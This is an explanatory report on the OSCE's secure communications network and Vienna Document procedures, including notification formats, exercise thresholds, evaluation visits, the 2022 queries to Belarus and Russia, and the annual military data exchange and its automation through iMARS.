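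The states still depend on Austria for electricity, internet connections and police protection. Austria has good reason to provide them, since it uses the network itself and hosts the OSCE. The states also depend on suppliers. The OSCE's advertisement for the assistant's post asks mainly for skills in products from Microsoft, Cisco and VMware, all American companies. A Russian official might well worry about that, although the advertisement doesn't show what equipment each capital uses.

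The third drawback is that a hub attracts spies. The servers give access to more than three decades of notifications and force data, and a log of who has written to whom. An intruder in Vienna might find everything, whereas one who broke into a single ministry would find only the messages that country had sent and received. Much of the archive would be of little use to a participating State, which already has its own copy of anything the others sent to all participants. The log, the messages to only a few recipients and the exchanges about cyber incidents would be more valuable. A government outside the OSCE would gain the most, because it receives none of this material.

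The cryptographic devices protect messages as they cross the internet, but not data that the server stores in readable form. To protect that data, the OSCE relies on firewalls, intrusion detection and regular checks of the log files. Its job advertisement also lists experience with "network separation" in a political or military organisation as an advantage. Network separation means keeping systems apart so that someone who breaks into one can't move on to the next. The advertisement doesn't show how far the OSCE has done this.

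The stations may be easier to attack than the servers. The OSCE's job advertisement *Network Management Officer* (2019) asked applicants to know Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting five years earlier. The 2022 advertisement mentions Windows 7 and 10, and an undated one mentions Windows 10 and 11. These lists of skills do not show which computers were in use, but they suggest that some capitals kept old ones for a long time, as one might expect when each government buys its own. Staff in Vienna can help by installing updates remotely. However, an intruder who took over the administrators' accounts could perhaps use the same access to reach computers in dozens of ministries, and might send a false notification from a genuine station. Checking where the message came from would not reveal the forgery.

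## Message formats and the path of a notification

After a station decrypts a message, the officer on duty still has to understand it. Governments may write in any of the CSCE's six working languages: English, French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish. Many of the states that adopted the Vienna Document 1992, including Norway and Turkey, used none of these for their own government business. If a question about troop movements reached Ankara at night in Italian and the officer on duty read only English, part of the 48 hours allowed for a reply would pass while somebody looked for a translator.

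### Headings in six languages

The states dealt with most of this problem by replacing sentences with forms. Under Annex II of the 1992 document, the CSCE states send messages, wherever possible, in formats with headings in all six languages. If a heading means "start date", for example, the sender fills in only the date. Anyone who reads one of the six languages can then use the message at once. The aim stated in the annex is "reducing the language element to a minimum".

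Some messages still need full sentences, such as the reasons for refusing a visit. The sender writes these in one of the six working languages, and a recipient who is unsure of the meaning may ask for clarification. Under Annex III, a statement by the chairman of the negotiations, the sender adds a translation into another working language when recipients need one to understand the message quickly. Each state had already named at least two languages in which it preferred to receive translations, so a Russian text with an English translation would suit every state that had listed English.

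This leaves translation to the sender, which is efficient because one translator in Moscow can save dozens of others the work. But the sender also decides whether the recipients need a translation, and the statement calls only for "due consideration" of their needs. A government could deliberately be slow or obscure without clearly breaking the rule.

Paragraph 147 of the document limits these arrangements to the network and leaves the status of the six languages unchanged elsewhere. Some governments probably feared that English would otherwise become the only language that mattered.

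### Format numbers and nil reports

The states attached the first formats to one of the two decisions on cost sharing, not to the Vienna Document itself. They have since adopted new formats after at least two of the document's revisions. The Forum for Security Co-operation adopted a set for the 1999 text in July 2000 (OSCE, *Notification Formats*, 2000) and another for the 2011 text on 30 May 2012 (OSCE, *Vienna Document 2011 Notification Formats*, 2012). The 2012 decision is one sentence long and refers to a separate document for the formats. The 2000 set was in its fifth revision when the Forum adopted it, so the design of the forms seems to have taken some negotiation.

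A new Vienna Document needs new formats because each format is written for a particular paragraph. The rule on unusual military activities, for instance, was paragraph 17 in 1992 and has been paragraph 16 since 1999. The rules also change. In 1992 a state had to report a temporary increase of more than 1,500 troops in an active combat unit, and by 1999 the threshold was 1,000.

Each format has a number, which appears in the reference of every message that uses it. Norway's notice about Cold Response 2026 had the reference CBM/NO/26/0003/F25/O. CBM stands for confidence-building measures, NO for Norway and 26 for the year. The next part, 0003, is a running number, and F25 is the format for announcing an exercise. The final O probably marks an original message rather than a correction.

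F11 is the format for replying to a question about unusual military activity under paragraph 16. F41 seems to be for any message that has no format of its own. Belarus used it in February 2022 for a voluntary notice about an exercise, according to *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022). Ukraine said in a statement published by the OSCE that it used F41 that November to explain that Russia's aggression made it impossible to take part in the next annual exchange.

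An officer who sees F11 knows before reading the text that the message is a reply, and which paragraph sets out what it must contain. Governments don't always use the numbers consistently. Belarus described one message as an F11 but gave it a reference containing F41. The running number helps ministries notice gaps. A ministry that has received a country's third and fifth messages of the year can ask what happened to the fourth. It may have been lost, or the sender may have addressed it to somebody else.

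Under the Vienna Document 1999, a state without armed forces must still send all the others a message saying so, called a NIL report, by 15 December, when the annual force data are due. If Iceland or Liechtenstein, which have no armed forces, sent nothing, other states couldn't tell whether it had no forces to report, had forgotten the deadline or had a broken station. The corresponding chapter of the 1992 text doesn't require this report.

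States with nothing to report must send a nil report, so anyone can find the missing states by checking the list. Like any message on the network, a nil report commits the government that sends it, and a photograph of a single tank battalion would show that it was false. A state that will be late with its defence plans and budgets must also announce the delay, explain it and give a new date.

### Announcing an exercise

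Suppose that Poland plans to host an exercise with 6,000 of its own soldiers and 4,000 Americans. Its defence ministry first has to work out whether the Vienna Document requires a notice. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) lists the thresholds in the current text, and reaching any one of them is enough:

- 9,000 troops, including support troops
- 250 battle tanks
- 500 armoured combat vehicles
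- 250 artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers of at least 100 mm calibre

With 10,000 soldiers, the exercise appears to qualify, but much depends on whom the ministry counts. The American counting rules are public, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance for the Implementation of the Vienna Document 1999 and Associated Documents* (2006). The guidance interprets the 1999 version of the Vienna Document, but the current version has the same troop and tank thresholds and the same notice period.

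American officers first check the structure of the exercise, which must involve a division, or at least two brigades or regiments, under a single operational command. A brigade counts as present if its command post is in the field, which the instruction takes to mean outside a garrison. The officers then add up the soldiers and weapons in the field, including support units. They leave out troops who are permanently stationed in the area and take part from their garrison.

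These rules can decide whether an exercise needs notice. If 1,500 of the Polish soldiers took part from their barracks, the count would fall to 8,500 and the exercise would need no notice, although just as many people would be training. Two exercises of 8,000 troops each, under separate commands, would not need notice either. The American reading also suits American interests. The instruction openly says that counting only troops outside garrisons protects the United States' ability to use its European bases as a staging area for operations elsewhere. Other governments may count differently, and the Vienna Document gives nobody the power to choose between their methods.

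If all 10,000 soldiers are in the field, Poland must send its notice at least 42 days before the start. Under the instruction, Poland counts back from the first day of the deployment phase, when the first units move out, even if the troops pass the threshold only later. If units start moving on 1 June and the main manoeuvres begin on 10 June, the notice is due by 20 April. If Poland counted from the manoeuvres instead, the notice would be due by 29 April, and its neighbours would have nine fewer days to ask questions.

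Poland sends the notice because it is the host. The American contingent is below 9,000, so the United States passes its figures to the Polish verification centre and does not have to notify separately. If it sent 9,500 soldiers, both governments would have to announce the same exercise. The European Command, the regional command responsible for the American troops, would then draft the American notice in the Arms Control Enterprise System, a web-based Pentagon program. The Joint Staff's office for international negotiations oversees the process.

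The main fields of the notice follow paragraphs 43 and 44 of the 1999 text. In this invented example, Poland might fill them in as follows.

| Paragraph | What the sender enters | Poland's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 43.1 and 43.2 | Name and general purpose | Spring exercise; training two brigades to work together |
| 43.3 | States taking part, with their troops and units | Poland, 6,000 and one brigade; United States, 4,000 and one brigade |
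| 43.4 | Level of command | Division |
| 43.5 | Start and end dates | 1 June and 25 June |
| 44.1.3 to 44.1.6 | Tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery and helicopters of each state | Poland, 90 tanks; United States, 80 tanks; and so on |
| 44.1.7 to 44.1.10 | Number and purpose of aircraft sorties, type of aircraft, level of air command | 240; close air support; fighters; wing |
| 44.1.11 and 44.1.12 | Gunfire and other support from ships | No; no |

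The notice also describes the area of the exercise. Nearly all the entries are numbers, dates, names, standard military terms or a plain yes or no, so officers in different countries can read them with very little help. Only the purpose needs a full sentence. On the American reading, the end date is the last day of the recovery phase, when the troops pack up and leave, so neighbouring states can check whether they have left by then.

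Standard terms also allow a sender to be vague. Under the instruction, American officers are to write "air to ground" instead of "battlefield air interdiction", which means attacking enemy forces behind the front before they can join the battle. The broader term is accurate, but the reader learns less about what the pilots are practising.

Amphibious landings, helicopter landings and parachute assaults have a lower notification threshold of 3,000 troops because, according to the instruction, they have more offensive potential. Once the landing is over, the ordinary thresholds apply. The host must also invite observers from the other states if an ordinary exercise reaches 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, or if a landing reaches 3,500 troops. For armoured combat vehicles and artillery, the observation thresholds are the same as those for notification, so an exercise with 500 armoured vehicles requires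 both a notice and invitations. Poland's exercise is below the observation thresholds, so it requires only a notice.

States don't have to give 42 days' notice of an alert, which is an exercise held without warning the troops, because announcing it that early would remove the surprise. The state announces an alert when it begins, and has to let observers in only if it lasts longer than 72 hours. Under the American instruction, an exercise can count as an alert even if headquarters planned it well in advance, so a government that doesn't want to give long notice has an incentive not to tell its troops beforehand.

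Governments have long known that large exercises can stay below the thresholds. In 2006 the American instruction already mentioned a new Forum decision that encouraged each state to announce its largest exercise even if it was below them. The Forum adopted a similar measure in 2012, according to the Arms Control Association. Both measures are voluntary, so a state that wants to hide an exercise can ignore them.

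### Arranging an evaluation visit

An evaluation visit takes more messages because two governments have to agree on a date and a place. Suppose Sweden wants to check whether a Hungarian brigade has the soldiers and tanks that Hungary reported in its annual force data.

On the morning of 4 May, Sweden sends its request over the network. The CSCE text of 1992 lists five parts for the request, and the later texts use much the same list. Sweden names the brigade and proposes a date, 10 May. It gives its preferred point of entry and expected time of arrival, the team's means of transport, and the names and ranks of the team's members. Hungary needs the names to issue visas and the arrival time to send somebody to meet the team at the airport.

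Hungary has 48 hours to answer, until the morning of 6 May. Its reply states whether the brigade will be available at its normal location on that date, and where and when the team should assemble. Hungary may refuse if the brigade is at its normal location but unavailable. Under the 1992 rules it then has to give its reasons and say how many days the brigade will be unavailable. It may refuse on these grounds up to five times a year, for no more than 30 days in total. Without a limit, a government could declare its weakest or most secret brigade permanently unavailable.

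Sweden and Hungary copy their messages to all the other states, although the visit concerns only the two of them. The main practical reason is probably the quota. Each state has to accept one visit a year for every 60 units it reports, or part of 60, up to a maximum of 15. A country with 40 units has to accept only one, and when Sweden takes it, the other governments need to know. The copies also help prevent two teams from asking for the same day, since no state has to host more than one visit at a time.

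The visit begins with a briefing by the commander or a deputy, and the team then sees the brigade's soldiers and major weapons. Hungary doesn't have to show it sensitive places or equipment. Afterwards Sweden reports to all the states. The 1992 text required only that it do so "expeditiously", but the current one sets a limit of 14 days, which in this case means 24 May. Governments that can't afford many visits of their own benefit most from these reports. If a team counts 70 tanks where Hungary listed 90, all the states will see both numbers, and Hungary will have to explain the difference.

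In the United States, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, carries out visits abroad and escorts foreign teams that visit American units. It also has to make sure enough trained linguists are available, because the six-language headings don't help with spoken conversations, such as those with a brigade commander.

The visit is the only step in these two examples where a foreign officer checks the sender's figures on site. It is also the easiest step to stop. The Arms Control Association notes that many states have not hosted physical inspections since 2020, ostensibly because of the pandemic.

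### The query to Belarus in February 2022

Paragraph 16 is useful when a state has not announced an activity or has not explained it well enough. Its 48-hour deadline for answering another government's questions is short for a large bureaucracy. In Washington, the State Department is responsible for such questions, but the military commands have the facts about the troops. If the question concerns American troops in Germany, the German government replies, and the Joint Staff's instruction requires the American forces to give Germany the information it needs. A single question may therefore pass through two foreign ministries, a regional command and a brigade headquarters, and the answer must return the same way.

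On 9 February 2022 Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia asked Belarus about Union Resolve 2022, a joint exercise with Russia that was due to begin the next day. More Russian soldiers were in Belarus at the time than at any point since the Cold War, according to NATO, and others were massing near Ukraine. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Baltic countries request Belarus to provide additional explanations* (2022) lists the three governments' questions: how many troops were taking part, of which types and from which units, where they were, how many weapons they had and when they would return to their normal bases. The governments also asked Belarus to admit observers.

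Most of these facts would have appeared in an ordinary exercise notice, but Belarus had not sent one, because it considered the exercise too small to require it. On 8 February it had sent a voluntary notice in format F41, which let it choose what to include. It had also cited Covid-19 precautions in turning down an inspection that Latvia had announced on 2 February under a separate agreement between the two countries.

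The reply was due on 11 February, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia seek from Belarus a detailed explanation*, and it arrived that afternoon. Estonian foreign ministry spokesperson Liisa Toots called the answers to the three states' specific questions "insufficient", according to ERR News' *Foreign ministry*. Latvia and Lithuania also found that information was missing. Belarus dates its reply to 12 February. It may have sent a second message, since the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence (2022) says that the Baltic states repeated their request that day. The log in Vienna should show which messages arrived and when.

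The three governments then asked for a meeting, which paragraph 16.2 requires to be held within 48 hours. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *After not receiving information on the military exercise “Union Resolve-2022”* (2022) gives the missing information as the reason. At the meeting on 14 February, Belarus said that the exercise was below the notification thresholds and that it had not been obliged to notify anyone. It listed its voluntary steps, including two statements to the Forum, briefings for military attachés and invitations to observers.

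Its claim about the thresholds may have been correct. Troops in garrisons or under separate commands might not count, at least by the American method, and no outside inspector had counted the rest. But Latvia pointed out that senior Russian and Belarusian officers had spoken publicly of considerable numbers of troops and equipment.

But the thresholds were largely irrelevant to the request, because paragraph 16 sets no minimum number of troops or tanks. It applies when an activity is unusual, unscheduled and militarily significant, and another state is worried about it. An exercise of 8,000 troops can meet all of these conditions if it takes place next to a country that fears an invasion. Belarus's neighbours had asked for an explanation under this paragraph, but Belarus had instead explained why another part of the document did not require it to notify them.

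The format and the deadline produced a written reply from Minsk within two or three days, with copies for every other government. They could not ensure that the reply was truthful or useful, because the government under suspicion writes it. Since 1999 the Vienna Document has required the reply to "dispel the concern", a stricter requirement than in the 1992 version. But it gives nobody the authority to reject an incomplete reply and require a better one.

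Belarus argued that the mechanism had never worked well. It said that in 1999 it had sent questions to several governments about NATO's military action against Yugoslavia, and that some had ignored them. If so, the mechanism does not guarantee an answer, although Belarus was defending itself when it said this. Belarus also complained that it had learned of its neighbours' reaction from the media, which quoted from its reply. This objection has some merit, because an official who expects the press to quote his answer will probably write less, even if he has nothing to hide.

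An evasive answer can still be informative. A government whose troops are going home loses little by giving the date, so its neighbours have reason to worry if it doesn't. Lithuania's foreign minister, Gabrielius Landsbergis, said before the reply was due that avoiding transparency raised "serious concerns over aggressive intentions". Evasion is weak evidence by itself, since armies also withhold details out of habit, but it was stronger when combined with the presence of troops near Ukraine's borders.

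Estonia's delegation summed up the 14 February meeting as "No clear response given" (ERR News, *OSCE*, 2022). The Baltic states then took the matter to a joint meeting of the Permanent Council and the Forum, where all the participating States sit. Lithuania said there, in a statement published by the OSCE, that the process can work only if the responding state answers openly.

On 19 February, Lithuanian and Latvian inspectors did see some of the troops. Belarus had invited them to a training range in the Brest region, the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence reported. Lithuania called the invitation a positive step but said that voluntary openness could only supplement the agreed measures. Latvia had already accused Belarus of "cherry picking" for refusing an inspection on health grounds and then offering a tour with its own programme. Five days after the visit, Russia invaded Ukraine,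 and some of its troops crossed the border from Belarus.

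## The annual data exchange and its automation

In February 2022, the Baltic governments asked Belarus when the troops would return to their normal bases. States tell one another where those bases are every December, in the annual exchange of military information under the Vienna Document. The December report is one of at least seven that each state owes a year. *The OSCE as a Yardstick for Multilateral Security* (Douglas 2025), a paper for the Berlin research institute SWP, lists most of the dates and notes which reports the public can read.

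| Deadline | What each state sends | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November | Calendar of next year's larger exercises, and early notice of any with more than 40,000 troops in the year after that | No |
| 15 December | Forces and planned new weapons, valid on 1 January | No |
| 15 April | Answers about matters such as the democratic control of its armed forces | Yes |
| 30 April | Global exchange: major weapons and personnel worldwide | No |
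| 31 May | Measures against landmines | Yes |
| 30 June | Arms exports and imports; small arms and ammunition | Mostly |
| Three months after the national budget is approved | Defence plans and military budget | No |

An unpublished return goes to other governments, including hostile ones, but not to the sender's own citizens. The secrecy makes some sense for the December return, which gives the position of every brigade headquarters and could serve as a list of targets. But it also stops journalists and independent analysts from comparing a government's figures with satellite pictures. Some returns eventually become public. Switzerland's return of December 1992 is now in an online archive of Swiss diplomatic papers (Dodis' *Vienna Document 1992. Annual Exchange of Military Information. Switzerland* (1992)).

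The November calendars help states enforce limits on exercises. Under the OSCE's 1999 text of the Vienna Document, a state may hold only one exercise of more than 40,000 troops in three years, and only if it has announced the exercise in advance and listed it in its calendar. It may hold at most six exercises a year with 13,000 to 40,000 troops, and at most three of those may exceed 25,000. Other governments can add up the entries in November and object before any troops move. States can still hold smaller exercises that aren't in the calendar, but they should keep these unlisted exercises "as few as possible".

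The CFE Treaty's own exchange took place on the same days in December. A leaked diplomatic cable, the US Mission to the OSCE's *CFE/CSBM* (2008), describes the joint exchange of 12 to 15 December 2008. Twenty-seven of the 30 treaty parties handed over their CFE data on paper. Russia, which had suspended its participation in the treaty, did not, but it still sent its much less detailed Vienna Document return. Fourteen states had delivered their data for the global exchange by the end of that month, four months early. The December and April returns now both describe forces as of 1 January, so a ministry can prepare them together.

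### What one entry contains

For each land brigade, a state reports the brigade's location, authorised peacetime strength and place in the chain of command, and whether it is active. The state also counts the brigade's weapons in seven categories, from battle tanks and helicopters to vehicles that lay bridges. One category is for "look-alikes", which resemble armoured troop carriers but have a different use. Without this category, an inspector who saw twenty look-alikes might think the brigade had hidden twenty troop carriers. For an air unit, the state names the airfield and lists the combat aircraft and helicopters.

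The authorised strength is the number of soldiers a brigade is supposed to have in peacetime, which may be far more than it actually has. A brigade listed as active may also be far below its wartime strength. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, American officers count a unit as active if it has more than 15% of its authorised wartime strength. The return therefore shows a brigade's equipment and authorised strength, but not how many soldiers it currently has.

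States supply technical data and photographs of each weapon type only once. The United States sent its collection on a CD-ROM in December 2002 and added eight versions of its Stryker armoured vehicle in 2006. Governments can still disagree about what belongs in a category. In 2008, as in 2007, Russia left the BRM-1K armoured vehicle out of its Vienna Document return. Every other state that owned the vehicle reported it as an infantry fighting vehicle. Anyone comparing totals across countries had to know this, because the omission lowered Russia's total.

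Each state also reports its total number of units, which sets its quota of evaluation visits. A 61st unit adds a second visit to the quota, so a government that wants fewer visits has a reason to merge two units or leave one out of its report.

### From paper books to data files

For years, states delivered the December data by hand. OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency*, a web article from around 2010, describes officials from what were then 56 participating States gathering in Vienna each year to exchange it. The United States gave the other delegations its data in a paperback book at a session of the Forum for Security Co-operation held for the exchange.

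The book took about three months to prepare. Around 15 September the Joint Staff sent the military commands a timetable. The European Command then collected the figures, and officials from across the Pentagon checked them at a conference in the first week of December. Other departments reviewed the result before it went to Vienna. The book was supposed to describe the forces as of 1 January, but the European Command could stop collecting data on 15 November. Part of the book was therefore a forecast, and the United States reported any changes in an F41 message at the start of the year.

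When states exchanged data only in books, a government that wanted to compare tank numbers across Europe had to copy them out of dozens of volumes. States therefore began exchanging data files alongside the paper, with American technical support. By December 2008 the files had overtaken the books, with 45 Vienna Document returns in electronic form and 44 on paper, by the US Mission's count. Among the other 11 of the 56 states, Iceland and Canada had sent nil reports, Canada presumably because it had no forces permanently based in the area the document covers. Five very small states still owed nil reports, and Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan had not sent their data.

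States prepare the files with Automated Data Systems, the network's application for entering force data. In OSCE's *Conflict Prevention Centre's Support for the Annual Exchange of Military Information* (2019), the Forum noted that states used it for the Vienna Document, the CFE Treaty, the global exchange and a regional agreement in the Balkans. The program saves the figures in DAT files with an agreed structure, and can also produce a PDF or a printout. The Forum wanted the program to work with the application that sends notifications, but also on computers not connected to that application, because some ministries do not allow outside software on their secure systems.

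The official return remained a paper document until 2022. On 16 November of that year, in OSCE's *Electronic Annual Exchange of Military Information* (2022), the Forum moved official delivery to the network, beginning with the returns due 29 days later. The new procedure has four steps:

1. Before the deadline, officials attend a workshop, in Vienna or remotely, where they check that the figures in their data files are consistent.
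2. The ministry prints the return and a cover letter certifying that it is authentic, and scans both, or merges an electronic copy of the return with the scanned letter.
3. It attaches the PDF and the checked data files to an F41 message, which goes to all participating States and the Conflict Prevention Centre.
4. If it later finds a mistake, it sends another F41 that describes the change and includes new versions of both files.

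The short notice was probably manageable because most states had been producing such files for more than a decade. States send a PDF as well as data because a government has to vouch for its figures, and officials are used to doing that with a signed letter. But this means every return has two versions, and if an official corrects a number in the PDF and forgets the data file, someone reading the PDF will see a different figure from someone using the software. The Forum reduces this risk by requiring both files with every correction.

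One advantage of the old meeting was that delegates could ask each other about problems in person. When Belarus failed to deliver its CFE data on paper in 2008, an American diplomat asked a Belarusian colleague about it after a Forum meeting and learned that there were "technical problems". The workshop keeps some of this contact, at least for the technicians who attend in person.

### What iMARS adds

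The OSCE first planned the Information Management and Reporting System, or iMARS, for its own staff. In a tender notice, it described a database that only authorised employees could open. The database would replace the Excel spreadsheets that the Conflict Prevention Centre used for its reports, and would cover the Vienna Document, the global exchange and the returns on arms transfers, small arms, landmines and democratic control. Some version probably existed by December 2021, when the OSCE was looking for a company to support it. Douglas writes that states have been able to use iMARS since 2024, so the OSCE evidently widened access.

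Officials prepare and send their returns with the network's other two applications, and iMARS then seems to combine the returns so that users can search, compare and display them. According to the OSCE's annual report for 2024, iMARS lets states receive updates over the network in real time and analyse the data on a map. An analyst in Helsinki could presumably use it to find every reported brigade near a border and see how its equipment had changed.

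"Real time" describes how quickly the database changes after new information arrives. If a brigade receives 30 tanks in February and its government sends no separate message about them, iMARS will not show them until the next annual return. The Centre's own control panel for updating the databases was due to work in real time only from early 2025, according to OSCE's *Letter from the Chairperson of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2024). The letter also reports that the OSCE extended iMARS to the Balkan agreement, under which Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia limit their heavy weapons.

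The OSCE has not published a list of errors that iMARS detects automatically. Officials check the data files at the workshop before iMARS receives the official return, so iMARS may mainly help people see the remaining errors, including delegates in Vienna and officials in the capitals. The OSCE runs an online course for both groups that covers the tool (OSCE's *Military information Exchanges Advanced FSC Programme*).

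Douglas interviewed military advisers from the delegations and ministries of selected states, OSCE staff and independent experts. They told her that iMARS had given states more reason to report correctly. Because it displays the data visually, others notice wrong information much sooner, and states have become more careful about what they send. Some states still do not use iMARS, and nobody can penalise them for that.

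The explanation is plausible, since few officials want 56 other governments to see their mistake on a map, but the evidence is thin. Douglas gives no count of errors before and after 2024, and the tool had been available for only about two years when her paper appeared. Some of the interviewees worked for the organisation that runs iMARS and had an interest in its success. It is also unclear what "careful" means in practice, since an official who checks the figures twice and one who leaves out a detail that would attract questions could both look careful to a colleague. The war in Ukraine gave governments another reason to watch what they sent in those years, and some began withholding data from others. Douglas can't separate the war's effect from the software's using these interviews.

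Douglas also found that states report especially reliably where the OSCE and the United Nations use overlapping forms. Saving officials work may therefore improve reporting as much as exposing their mistakes does, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

### A mismatch between two years

The following example is invented. A country has a 2nd Division with two tank brigades, and reports these numbers of tanks in successive years.

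| | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4th Brigade | 90 | 50 |
| 7th Brigade | 40 | 40 |
| 2nd Division, total | 130 | 130 |

In the first year, the two brigades' tanks add up to the division's total. In the second, the brigades have 90 tanks between them, but the division still reports 130, so 40 tanks are unaccounted for. A simple program can find the discrepancy by adding up one column, and can also flag the drop in the 4th Brigade by comparing the two years. It could do the same for every division in Europe in a few seconds.

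Suppose the country had instead written, "The 4th Brigade continued its modernisation and now has 50 tanks. The 7th Brigade is unchanged, and the division maintains its previous strength." Nothing here looks wrong. To spot the problem, a reader would have to find the previous year's text, work out what "previous strength" meant and do the sum by hand.

The mismatch doesn't prove deception. A clerk may have copied last year's total by mistake, or the 40 tanks may be in a depot that belongs to the division rather than to either brigade, since a formation such as a division reports everything it holds, at least under the American rules. But the other governments can now ask specifically about those 40 tanks.

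### Consistent data and true data

If the country answers by correcting the division's total to 90, the figures add up again and the software flags nothing more. The corrected return is true if the army scrapped the 40 tanks and false if it hid them in a forest, but the data file is the same in both cases. A government that intends to deceive will probably make sure its numbers add up, so its data may well contain fewer inconsistencies than data an honest ministry compiled in a hurry.

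The OSCE describes on-site inspections as the way to verify that states hold what they have declared. Under the 1999 text, an evaluation team could visit the 4th Brigade and count its 50 tanks. But the host has to show only the unit that the team has come to see, so the team could confirm that figure without learning anything about the other 40 tanks. If the team visits the division's headquarters instead, the host "may" show the division's own soldiers and weapons, but those of its brigades are not part of the visit. Satellites can help, although a tank under a roof is hard to see from above. Douglas reports that inspections and visits still take place every week at the regional level, but not all states accept them.

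Consistent data can still be valuable without a visit. By its own figures, Azerbaijan was 161 tanks and 119 artillery pieces over its CFE limits in 2008, up from 99 and 64 the year before. A government has little reason to invent a violation of its own, so the true excess was probably at least this large. The exchange let every treaty party see the excess growing, but it had not stopped Azerbaijan from adding weapons.

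### The Centre's surveys and reminders

The Conflict Prevention Centre (CPC) helps states see which data have arrived and which are missing. A month before the annual meeting on how states carry out the Vienna Document, it sends them a survey of the data they have exchanged and asks them to confirm or correct it. It also gives all participating States regular factual summaries, which under the 1999 text "will not entail any conclusions by the CPC". For example, it could report that a division's total had stayed at 130 while the figure for its brigades had fallen to 90, but it would have to leave any accusation to governments.

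The states probably wanted this restriction because the Centre works for all of them. If it called one country's figures false, that country could block the OSCE's budget or stop sending data. In 2018 Robin Mossinkoff, an official at the Centre, told the Forum that the Centre could "only do so much" for transparency but could present the data more coherently (OSCE, 2018). The same restraint applies to public returns. When the OSCE circulated Canada's report on arms transfers in August 2025, it added a notice that the Secretariat had not altered the content and took no responsibility for it.

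The 1999 text only encouraged states to send the Centre copies, so the Centre depended partly on voluntary cooperation for its information. The 2022 decision makes the Centre an addressee of every official return in the December and April exchanges. On request, it can combine these returns into a single set, so a ministry does not have to assemble 57 files itself.

Since November 1998, the Forum has had a procedure for reminding states that miss the deadline for their returns (OSCE). It revised the procedure in July 2002 and attached a list of the annual deadlines (OSCE's *Forum for Security Co-operation Decision No. 10/02*). A separate procedure, from 2019, covers stations that lose their connection. A state that has sent neither its data nor an explanation must give its reasons at the annual meeting and name a date by which it will comply. It faces some embarrassment in front of the other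 delegations but no penalty. Even that embarrassment has become less certain since the war began. The annual politico-military meetings did not take place in 2024 because the states could not agree to hold them, according to the Forum chair's letter.

Some states are late because they have too few staff. The officials who prepare the returns often have to organise inspections as well, and Douglas found that the workload is a particular burden for smaller states. Workload could explain why four Central Asian states, which had armies to describe, were missing returns in 2008. It is a weaker explanation for San Marino and Monaco, which owed only nil reports. Their foreign ministries are very small and may not have assigned anyone to write them.

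Software and training can reduce the work. By December 2024, over 140 people from 18 states had taken the OSCE's new online courses on subjects such as the data exchanges and the Vienna Document. A state may also ask any other state for help with its Vienna Document obligations. But several governments have cut their verification staff to save money or for political reasons, and experienced officers are leaving Vienna. Their successors may know how to submit a file but not which of its figures to question. Even so, officials from smaller states told Douglas that the exchange was strategically important to them, and that it gave them a fallback if political disputes stopped the OSCE's formal bodies from working.

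## What happened when states stopped sending to each other

Governments began withholding military data from one another long before the war in Ukraine, and the first large gap in the exchanges came under the CFE Treaty. In 1999 its parties signed an adapted version that set limits for each country instead of the geographical zones in the original. NATO states refused to bring it into force until Russia withdrew its troops from Moldova and Georgia. This dispute led Russia to suspend the original treaty in December 2007, according to *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox* (Glod, 2025).

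For almost four years after that, the NATO states continued to apply the treaty towards Russia and looked for a compromise, although Russia sent no CFE data. When talks failed in 2011, the NATO states stopped applying the treaty towards Russia. Russia kept its seat on the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's committee, until March 2015, and afterwards Belarus represented it there indirectly. Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, and the NATO states then suspended the treaty altogether. Belarus suspended it in May 2024, as Graef notes.

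The 2023 withdrawal had little effect on what Russia and NATO told each other, because they had exchanged no CFE data for about twelve years. For most of that time, the Vienna Document returns that Russia sent every December until 2021 partly filled the gap.

These returns were a poor substitute because they gave less detail and there were no limits to check the numbers against. They were also incomplete. According to the US State Department's yearly compliance report (2023), the last one omitted Russian forces in the Georgian territories of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two types of combat aircraft and one type of attack helicopter. The BRM-1K armoured vehicle, which Russia had left out in 2008, was still missing.

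### The break in 2022

On 10 January 2022 Latvia told Russia that it wanted to carry out an inspection starting in Bryansk, near the point where Russia, Belarus and Ukraine meet. Russia accepted the next day. On 21 January it cancelled the inspection, citing a new wave of Covid-19, and paused all such visits on its territory. The pause was not unusual at first, since 18 OSCE states had paused some or all of their visits at the start of that year, but only five still had a pause in place by the end. Russia extended its own pause on the day it invaded Ukraine, and in May made it indefinite, still blaming the Omicron variant.

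Ukraine questioned Russia on 11 February, two days after the Baltic states had questioned Belarus. Russia replied in two messages, on 13 and 14 February, that it "is not conducting any type of significant military activity" reportable under the Vienna Document. It did not attend the meeting Ukraine had requested for 15 February or a joint session of the Permanent Council and the Forum on 18 February.

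By 22 February more than 100 Russian battalion tactical groups were near Ukraine. These are mixed units with a nominal strength of about 750 soldiers each. The US State Department estimated how many troops were concentrated near Belgorod and Valuyki by multiplying the 22 groups there by their nominal strength.

| | Estimate for the 22 groups | Notification threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 16,500 | 9,000 |
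| Tanks | 220 | 250 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 660 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 396 | 250 |

The groups could have stayed below all four thresholds only if they had little more than half their full number of soldiers and were also short of vehicles and guns. Nobody outside Russia had counted the troops on the ground, but the margin is wide. Russia's denial also had the same flaw as Belarus's, because a state can ask about unusual activity of any size.

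After the invasion, Ukraine declared that it would no longer meet its reporting obligations. According to Douglas, this led other states to stop exchanging information over the network with Russia, and with Belarus as its co-aggressor.

Her account could give the impression that most of Europe cut Russia off, which doesn't seem to have happened. Many states, including the United States, still sent Russia their annual force data, according to the US State Department (2024). Russia's own complaints point the same way. Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange*, quotes a letter from Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of Russia's arms control delegation in Vienna, which announced that Russia would not send its data for 2023. (The article dates the letter to January 2022, but it must be from January 2023, since the data were due in December 2022.)

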